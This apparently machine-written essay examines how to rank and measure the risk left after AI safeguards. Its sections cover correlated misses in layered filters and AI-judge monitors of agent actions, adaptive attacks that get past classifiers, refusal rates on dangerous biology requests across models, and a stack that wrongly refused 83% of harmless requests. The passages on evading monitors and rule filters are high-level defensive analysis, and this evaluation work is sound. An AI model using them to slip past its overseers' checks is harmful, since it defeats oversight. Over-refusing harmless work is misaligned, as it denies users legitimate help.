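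The method may recommend very little when the shares are uncertain. If each share in the example could be ten percentage points higher or lower, the pair of limits and detector would no longer be dominated, and neither would training with warnings. Every safeguard would then be in some of the remaining sets but not all of them. Fliedner and Liesiö (2016), in *Adjustable robustness for multi-attribute project portfolio selection*, point out that such results can be too conservative for real decisions, so they limit how many scores may differ from their most likely values at the same time. If only one share in the example may be wrong, only the original two pairs remain.

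### Layers that miss the same attacks

Developers often justify layering safeguards by arguing that an attack that gets past one will probably fail at the next. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), this approach, known as defence in depth, is appealing because no single technique guarantees sufficient safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends layers whose failures are uncorrelated in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

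If one safeguard misses a share *p₁* of attacks and another misses *p₂*, both miss

*p₁p₂* + *ρ* × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) × *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. This exact formula comes from Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* If the misses are independent, *ρ* is zero and the shares simply multiply. A and B in the first example miss 40% and 45% of attempts, so they would both miss 18% if they were independent. They actually miss 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.82.

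Software failures that were assumed to be independent have often turned out to be correlated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also describes a newer, unreviewed study of code from twelve AI models. In that study, a majority vote among five of the programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

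*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. A set of fixed rules that looks for patterns in the text missed 13.4%. Yet the rules and one judge both missed only seven actions, or 1.3%, which is about the rate expected if their errors were independent. Like C in the example, the rules were the better second safeguard even though they missed more actions on their own.

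Improving a safeguard's own score didn't necessarily improve the set either. When Yang added rules about cloud services, the share of dangerous actions that the rule layer failed to stop fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the new rules caught nothing that had slipped past any set of three judges. A crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of actions on its own did catch a few. (These figures count an action sent to a human for review as missed. Counting it as caught instead reversed five of Yang's conclusions, so an evaluator has to know whether anyone will actually do the reviewing.)

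No attacker adapted to the safeguards in these tests, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection from outside their usual domain.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around an older open model, Vicuna-7B, against attacks that adapt. A classifier that reads both requests and answers cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, but a second kind succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. The ranking of two safeguards may therefore depend on the attacker as well as on the other layers. The researchers could not show that safeguards failed together because their mechanisms were similar. No pair failed together measurably more often than two runs of the same attack succeeded together on the unprotected model.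 Some requests are easier to get answered, and a safeguard with a different mechanism may not help with those.

They also found that predictions based on combining separate measurements of the safeguards were too favourable. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks passed the assembled safeguards than predicted. In one test, the safeguards also wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

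An evaluator can measure overlap by sending the same requests to every candidate safeguard and saving each verdict. With ten candidates, ten runs are enough to estimate how many requests would get past every safeguard in each of the 1,024 possible sets. But safeguards that run one after another can change what the next one receives, so the evaluator should assemble the two or three best sets and attack them again before choosing.

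### Attackers who choose where to attack

A score computed before the company installs a safeguard may no longer be accurate afterwards. Suppose 70% of fraudsters reach the assistant through its website and 30% through a partner's app. One filter stops 80% of attempts on the website and none in the app, and a second stops 50% in both. If nobody changes route, the first filter stops 56% of attempts and the second 50%. But if more than about 11% of the website's fraudsters move to the app in response to the first filter, the second stops more.

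Terrorism analysts have disagreed about how to account for such responses. In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the government's bioterrorism risk assessment, which assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices much as engineers do for part failures. The committee called for models in which terrorists observe defences and pursue their own aims. Ezell and colleagues challenged this in 2010, defending expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that probabilities always depend on what the analyst knows, for both terrorism and natural hazards.

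Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can use the defender's ranking. If the defender ranks five attacks by likelihood, an attacker might avoid the top two as too well defended and the bottom two as too hard, and choose the one in the middle. The ranking would then be wrong because the attacker used it. Another attacker might try whichever attack the defender considers most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack would then always be the one attempted, even if the defender had ranked the attacks at random.

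A secret ranking can mislead too, because the attacker may learn things the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, reducing its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing each toll to 200,000. The attacker chooses the attack that seems more likely to succeed. B ranks first, so a defender who follows the ranking protects heavily against B. The expected deaths then depend on what the attacker can find out beforehand.

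| The attacker can learn whether | Heavy defence against B | Light defence against both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attack will work | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| A will work, and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the first row, the attacker learns nothing and tries B. In the second, the attacker learns that B would fail and switches to A, so the heavy defence against B is useless. In the third, the attacker tries A if it would work, and otherwise tries B if that would work. A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the option with the smaller worst case, which is the light defence. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation, when the attackers' probabilities are unknown.

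Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the proposed methods would work for a full analysis. In their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox reply that analysts can't consider information they don't have, and that a single counterexample refutes a general claim. They are right about the general claim, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the ranking misleads in practice. In their example, following the ranking is best when the attacker can learn little.

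Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, argues that threats must be ranked somehow because time and money are limited. He recommends simple numerical models together with expert judgement, and rejects rankings based on categories such as low, medium and high. Analysts can reasonably use such a ranking to choose which threats to study first. To decide how to allocate money, they also have to consider what attackers would do under each allocation, as in the table.

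### When another model will answer

If one AI model refuses to help someone, they can ask another. Suppose refusal training stops 90% of the people who want a model's help with a biological weapon, and screening by suppliers of laboratory materials would stop 30% of them whichever model they used. If more than two thirds of the people the model refuses get equally good help elsewhere, screening stops more people overall. Access to other models probably wouldn't change the ranking of two kinds of refusal training, since users could evade both in the same way, but it could reverse the ranking of refusal training and a safeguard outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that one developer's safeguards may become obsolete if others release similar models without any, and considers measures outside the models especially critical in that case.

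*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how uneven refusals are across models. The team at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote 398 requests about dangerous biology that models should refuse for general users, and 144 harmless requests that models should answer. The 52 models tested refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous requests. No model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, refused more than 47.1%.

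A harmful request gets through a layered system only if every layer misses it, but a person who can choose among models needs only one that answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous requests, and six models including it together answered only 388. Making an already cautious model refuse more would therefore hardly have changed which requests the group answered. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the most robust safeguards offer little practical security if highly capable, permissive open models are freely available.

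The open models' capability matters because BioTIER records whether a model gives a substantive answer, but not whether the answer is correct or useful. If the permissive models make more mistakes than the models that refuse, those refusals still prevent some harm. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones, so this benefit may not last long at any given level of capability.

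The models also shared a blind spot. Most of them answered every request on one theme, which accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous requests that the four strictest models answered. Marshall and colleagues want developers to adopt a common minimum standard, but acknowledge that uniform approaches could create more such blind spots.

### Scores that go out of date

The order of the models was not stable either. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models on 2 July 2026, only weeks after the first tests, using the same requests and grading.

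| Model | Dangerous requests refused, May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro moved from last to second among the four models. Over the same period, the share of its refusals that came from API filters rose from none to almost all. Attackers had no part in these changes. SecureBio takes them as evidence that developers modify their safeguards over time, and says that scores change "from one day to the next". A company that chose among these models by their refusals in May would have had to repeat the comparison in July.

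A rank also depends on which models are compared. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam came second of 13 on the same dangerous requests, refusing 64.6% of them. At least 16 of the 52 models in SecureBio's first tests scored higher.

### A level for the whole set

If overlap and adaptation make scores for single safeguards unreliable, evaluators can score the whole set instead. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed a version of this in its June 2026 paper *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The paper notes that current evaluations concentrate on safeguards in the model and leave out others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches how evaluators could combine results for all of these safeguards into composite "safeguard levels", which would help them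 judge whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against different kinds of attacker.

Several of its recommendations address problems described above. Developers would report results for each major way they offer a model, since its safeguards may differ between platforms. They would also report how they reassess the safeguards after new findings, and would make requirements stricter as the model becomes more useful for biological misuse. Shared benchmarks would make results comparable across companies.

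A safeguard level would be an ordinal score for a set of safeguards, so how evaluators combine the parts matters, as it does in a risk matrix. If they rated each layer separately and averaged the ratings, two layers that miss the same attacks would score the same as two layers with the same ratings that each catch attacks the other misses. Testing the layers together would reveal the difference.

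Each deployment also needs separate levels for different attackers. The ranking of two deployments can reverse when an attacker tries many times, as it did for the refusal training and the filter compared earlier, so a single level for each could not rank them correctly for both casual and persistent users.

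## What rough absolute values can and cannot decide

A developer can use a ranking to find the best safeguard, but not to decide whether it is good enough, whether it is worth its cost, or when to stop adding more. These decisions depend on how large the remaining risk is. Nobody knows the risk of a catastrophe precisely, but even an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten can be enough to make some of these decisions.

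### An estimate on both sides of a limit

A *risk threshold* is a fixed level of risk or capability that triggers a predetermined action. Suppose a developer has decided not to release any model that adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. It estimates that its new model would add 3 in 10,000 with safeguard A and 5 in 10,000 with safeguard B. The developer trusts each estimate to within a factor of ten, mostly because it is unsure how many people would attempt an attack. That uncertainty affects both estimates equally.

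The true figure is then between 0.3 and 30 in 10,000 with A, and between 0.5 and 50 with B. A leaves 60% as much risk as B throughout these ranges, so the developer should prefer A. But the limit falls inside A's range, so the developer doesn't know whether it may release the model. If the estimate can be off by a factor of ten in either direction, only an estimate below 0.1 in 10,000 or above 10 in 10,000 would settle the question.

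How much more risk the developer has to remove depends on which figure the limit applies to. In the table, the true value is assumed to be log-uniform over A's range.

| The limit applies to | Value with A | Share of the remaining risk still to remove |
|---|---|---|
| The central estimate | 3 in 10,000 | 67% |
| The mean | 6.4 in 10,000 | 84% |
| The top of the range | 30 in 10,000 | 97% |

A threshold therefore has to specify which figure it applies to, such as the central estimate or the mean, as well as the level. For example, with a central estimate of 0.6 in 10,000 and the same margin, the mean is 1.3 in 10,000, so the model would pass on the central estimate but fail on the mean.

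Reporting the estimate as a band can hide uncertainty about whether the true value is above the limit. An estimate of 3 in 10,000 falls in the band from 1 to 10 in 10,000, which lies entirely above the limit. But on the same assumption, there is a 26% chance that the true value is below the limit.

### What a safeguard is worth, and when to stop

Now suppose the chat company expects fraud losses of $500,000 a year. Each further safeguard would cost $60,000 a year and halve the remaining losses. The first would prevent $250,000, the second $125,000, the third $62,500 and the fourth about $31,000, so the company should buy three. If the true losses are ten times higher, it should buy six. If they are ten times lower, the first safeguard would prevent only $25,000, and the company should buy none.

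The company can still work out how large losses must be for each safeguard to be worth buying. The first is worth buying if losses exceed $120,000, the second if they exceed $240,000, and the third if they exceed $480,000. If the company could establish that losses are at least $300,000, even without a precise estimate, it could buy the first two immediately and investigate further before deciding on the third.

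A tenfold error moves the stopping point by only about three safeguards here because each safeguard halves the remaining losses. If each removed only 10% of them, the same error would move it by about 22.

### Developers' thresholds as ordered levels

AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do instead of estimating risk directly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds that developers had published for cyberattacks. OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.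 Developers use such levels to decide when to escalate a decision, restrict a release or add safeguards.

High and Critical form an ordinal scale. An evaluator can place a model on it by comparing the model's abilities with the description of each level, without estimating how much harm would follow. But whoever decides what action each level requires still has to judge the size of the risk. If they require expensive safeguards at High, they are assuming that the risk at that level is large enough to justify them.

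*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that capabilities are only the source of risk, and that capability thresholds do not measure the risk itself. Two equally capable models could pose very different risks if one were available to everyone and the other only to a few vetted customers.

The same label can also mean different things at different companies. Amazon's Critical level covers a model that helps a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Microsoft uses High for a model that gives people with low to medium skills meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. A model that still needs a skilled human partner could therefore be Critical for Amazon but not for OpenAI.

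An ordinal level doesn't show how close a model is to the next level. A model just short of High gets the same label as one that is nowhere near it. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds so that developers know when they are approaching one.

### Comparing a rough value with a known one

Analysts can make sense of an unfamiliar risk by comparing it with a better-studied one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. This limit equals one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. To compare an AI risk with this limit, an analyst would have to choose an equivalent of the flight hour, such as a conversation or a year of operation, and the result would depend on that choice.

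Yearly deaths can be compared more directly. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk of epidemics deliberately caused by individuals or very small groups. In the main scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. Without safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected yearly deaths rise from 2,000 (90% interval 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000).

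We can compare these figures with the 44,534 yearly road deaths that Kim and Potluri used as a yardstick. The whole interval without AI's help lies below that number, so we can say that toll is smaller despite the uncertainty. The interval with AI's help extends to both sides of it, so we can't say which toll is larger. Even the clear comparison leaves out an important difference in timing, because road deaths happen every year, while the expected toll of epidemics averages many years without any deaths and a rare year with perhaps millions.

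Conclusions about dollar thresholds are just as sensitive to the estimates behind them. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million each, and concludes that the scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which Righetti gives as $100 billion. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates, with medians that rose from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year. At the same value per death, the additional 6,000 deaths would come to about $50 billion, half the threshold.

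Righetti and the reviewers agree closely by the standards of this subject. Both expect AI to multiply the toll, one by a factor of seven and the other by four. But their estimates fall on different sides of the threshold, though Righetti's is almost exactly on it.

### Calibration moves scores across a threshold

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Analysts can improve poorly calibrated scores by using known outcomes to fit a function that converts each score into a better probability. An increasing function keeps the scores in the same order, but it can move some of them across a fixed threshold and so change decisions.

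Xu and colleagues measured this effect in their study of image generators. Their automatic judge scored images for whether they showed a given concept, such as unsafe content or a particular person. They fitted these scores to human labels using isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never reverses the order of two scores. With a threshold of 0.60, the original and refitted scores led to different decisions for 16.9% of the images in one test group of 192. Across the six groups, each group's highest share at any threshold ranged from 9.7% to 16.9%, and the largest changes came at thresholds near the middle of the scale.

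Because the function never reverses the order of two scores, all the decisions that change at a given threshold change in the same direction. Suppose it converts 0.72 into 0.60 and every lower score into something below 0.60. With a threshold of 0.60, images that originally scored between 0.60 and 0.72 now fall below the threshold, and no other decisions change. The analyst could restore the old decisions by lowering the threshold, but the threshold would then no longer correspond to a 60% chance.

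Refitting made the scores more reliable. In the group with the 16.9% change, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 17.6 to 8.1 percentage points. Xu and colleagues measured only how often the decisions differed, so they don't claim that the new decisions were more often correct.

This kind of correction requires many labelled outcomes, and there are none for engineered epidemics. Researchers can instead ask forecasters related questions that will soon have answers, and check how accurate their forecasts are.

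### What experts expected of epidemics and safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* was the largest study of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons when it appeared in 2025. It surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised that estimate for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities and for several combinations of capabilities and safeguards.

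| Situation | Median expert's yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

One of the two safeguards would have AI companies keep their most capable models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks. The other would legally require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together they remove about two thirds of the total risk in the influenza scenario and almost nine tenths of the increase due to AI. These shares come from group medians, so individual experts may have expected quite different reductions.

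Experts and generalists both expected the capabilities to raise the risk and the safeguards to lower it substantially, and their figures for the capabilities were similar. But the 0.4% figure is for both safeguards together, so it doesn't show which one is better. A government that could introduce only one would need a separate forecast for each.

The figures can help decide whether the pair is worth its cost. A fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, or 0.85 percentage points, means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year, because the epidemic in question would kill more than 100,000 people. At Righetti's value per death, this is worth about $7 billion a year. If the estimate is right to within a factor of ten, the value lies between $0.7 billion and $70 billion. Safeguards that cost $300 million a year would be worthwhile throughout that range, but the estimate wouldn't settle whether to spend $3 billion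 a year.

It is harder to say whether the remaining risk is acceptable. With both safeguards, AI still adds 0.1 percentage points, or 10 in 10,000, to the baseline. That is ten times the limit in the first example, but as a small difference between two rough figures, it is much less reliable than either. If the 0.4% should have been 0.35%, the addition would be half as large.

Most participants thought that AI wouldn't match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so in April 2025. The experts gave their 1.5% forecast on the assumption that AI had reached that level, so this finding doesn't invalidate it. But their forecast for the world as it now is may be closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

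### A laboratory trial and the forecasts of it

A later randomised trial tested how much AI helps novices in a laboratory, which is one link between AI capabilities and epidemics. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several LLMs from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the group with LLMs, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without them.

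If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages correspond to four and five people. The difference was not statistically significant, and a simple approximation gives a 95% interval from about nine percentage points worse with LLMs to six points better. The trial is therefore compatible with LLMs nearly doubling the success rate. It also provides little evidence about the more capable models released since.

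The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The table shows their median forecasts and the ratio between the two medians.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
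| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to both success rates and the virologists were furthest off, but the virologists came closest to the ratio between them. With only 17 virologists, this may be luck. In the full sample, the median forecast was 1.8 times too high without LLMs and 5.2 times too high with them, so most of the error remained in the ratio.

The errors in the two surveys also went in opposite directions. Participants in the first expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a written test, while those in the second overestimated how much it would help people with laboratory work. Correcting a forecast of epidemics based on only one of these results could make the forecast worse.

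The Institute asked the same 77 people about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, at least a quarter of the forecasters would put the risk below it and at least half would put the risk above it.

This spread also weakens the case for the $300 million safeguards. The lower quartile is one-sixtieth of the median. If the safeguards' benefit shrank in proportion, it would be about $120 million a year, less than they cost. Checking a decision across a range of values is reliable only if the range is wide enough, and a factor of ten was too narrow here.

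The groups agreed much more on the direction of change. All expected a higher risk of an outbreak if a future trial found that more novices succeeded with LLMs. If the success rate were 25% with LLMs and 5% without, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. If half the novices succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%.

After learning the real results, 65 of the forecasters answered again: 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, although the Institute's summary says that most revised it downwards. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately started from a median of 0.18%. That is close to the others' figure, given how much the forecasters disagreed, so the best predictors of the trial didn't have a very different view of the danger.

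### The case for putting numbers on everything

SaferAI, the organisation behind *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, argues that developers should estimate the whole chain from capability to harm. In its method, experts judge how each factor in a risk model would change if AI could solve test tasks of a given difficulty. The aim is to support claims such as "if a model scores above X on this test, we can be 90% confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year". For a threshold of $1 billion, such a claim is more useful than a single best guess because it includes the modellers' confidence that a model exceeds the threshold.

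SaferAI also argues that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the real damage hardly changes, reviewers know something is wrong. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to refute. At present, though, reviewers can seldom compare predictions with real damage.

Nuclear power offers some support for the argument, because the first large probabilistic study of American reactors ordered the contributions to risk in a way that held up better than its absolute values. The study, published in 1975, drew heavy criticism for its estimates, and the regulator withdrew part of its endorsement in 1979. But it had also found that relatively minor failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with such minor failures.

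For thresholds on cyber risk, Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of linked variables in which the probability of each variable depends on those that influence it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model would substantially help criminals with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. If it would, there is a 60% chance that yearly losses exceed a limit, and if it wouldn't, the chance is 10%. The overall chance of exceeding the limit is

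0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30%

The developer then runs a test that flags 90% of models that would help substantially and 30% of those that wouldn't. If the test flags the model, the chance that it would help rises to

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 67%

and the chance of exceeding the limit rises to 43%. If the test doesn't flag the model, these chances fall to 9% and 14%. Under a rule that requires more safeguards whenever the chance of exceeding the limit is above 25%, the test result would decide the matter.

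The network shows how the evidence leads to the decision and how much depends on guesses. If the chance of exceeding the limit without the model's help were 30% instead of 10%, the overall chance after a clean test would be 33%, and the rule would require more safeguards whatever the test found. The developer would learn more from investigating that first number than from improving the test.

A more serious objection is that a detailed model can hide disagreement. Experts may agree about each step of an attack but disagree about the total damage, because some expect profitable attacks to attract more criminals or expect defenders to respond. If the modeller asks only about the steps, the final figure will look like a consensus, even though the modeller alone decided how to combine the experts' answers.

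Defenders of detailed models can reply that narrow questions are easier to answer, and that experts who give only a total may each have a different scenario in mind. Both sides have a point, so it helps to ask for both kinds of estimate. Righetti's reviewers gave their own figures for the parts of the model as well as overall judgements. If the parts combine to give a much larger or smaller total than the experts expect, either the model is missing something or the experts haven't thought through what their answers imply.

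### Safer than something else, or safe

The difference between ranking and measuring also appears in *safety cases*. Touzet and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of argument. A comparative argument is that a system is no worse than a baseline, such as the people or software it replaces. A risk-based argument may instead be that the remaining risk is below an acceptable level.

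A comparative argument only needs to rank the systems by risk, but it doesn't show that either system is safe. Lee and colleagues point out that AI systems often replace human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. Total harm also depends on how much a system is used. If an AI system that assesses bids for government contracts makes half as many serious errors per bid as officials do, but the government uses it for ten times as many bids, the number of serious errors rises fivefold.

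An argument that a system is safe in absolute terms requires confidence in many separate claims. If a safety case depends on 20 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 82%. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, the developer would need to be about 99.95% sure of each claim. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes, the assumption that such claims are independent is often doubtful.

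A comparison can show that a system is acceptable if the system it is compared with is acceptable. A regulator that has accepted the risk from one model can accept a new model on the same grounds, without a precise value for either, if the new model is at least as safe in every scenario and no more widely used. The developer should compare later versions with the model the regulator originally accepted. If it compares each version only with the one before and tolerates a 10% increase in risk each time, the tenth new version could be 2.6 times as dangerous as the original.
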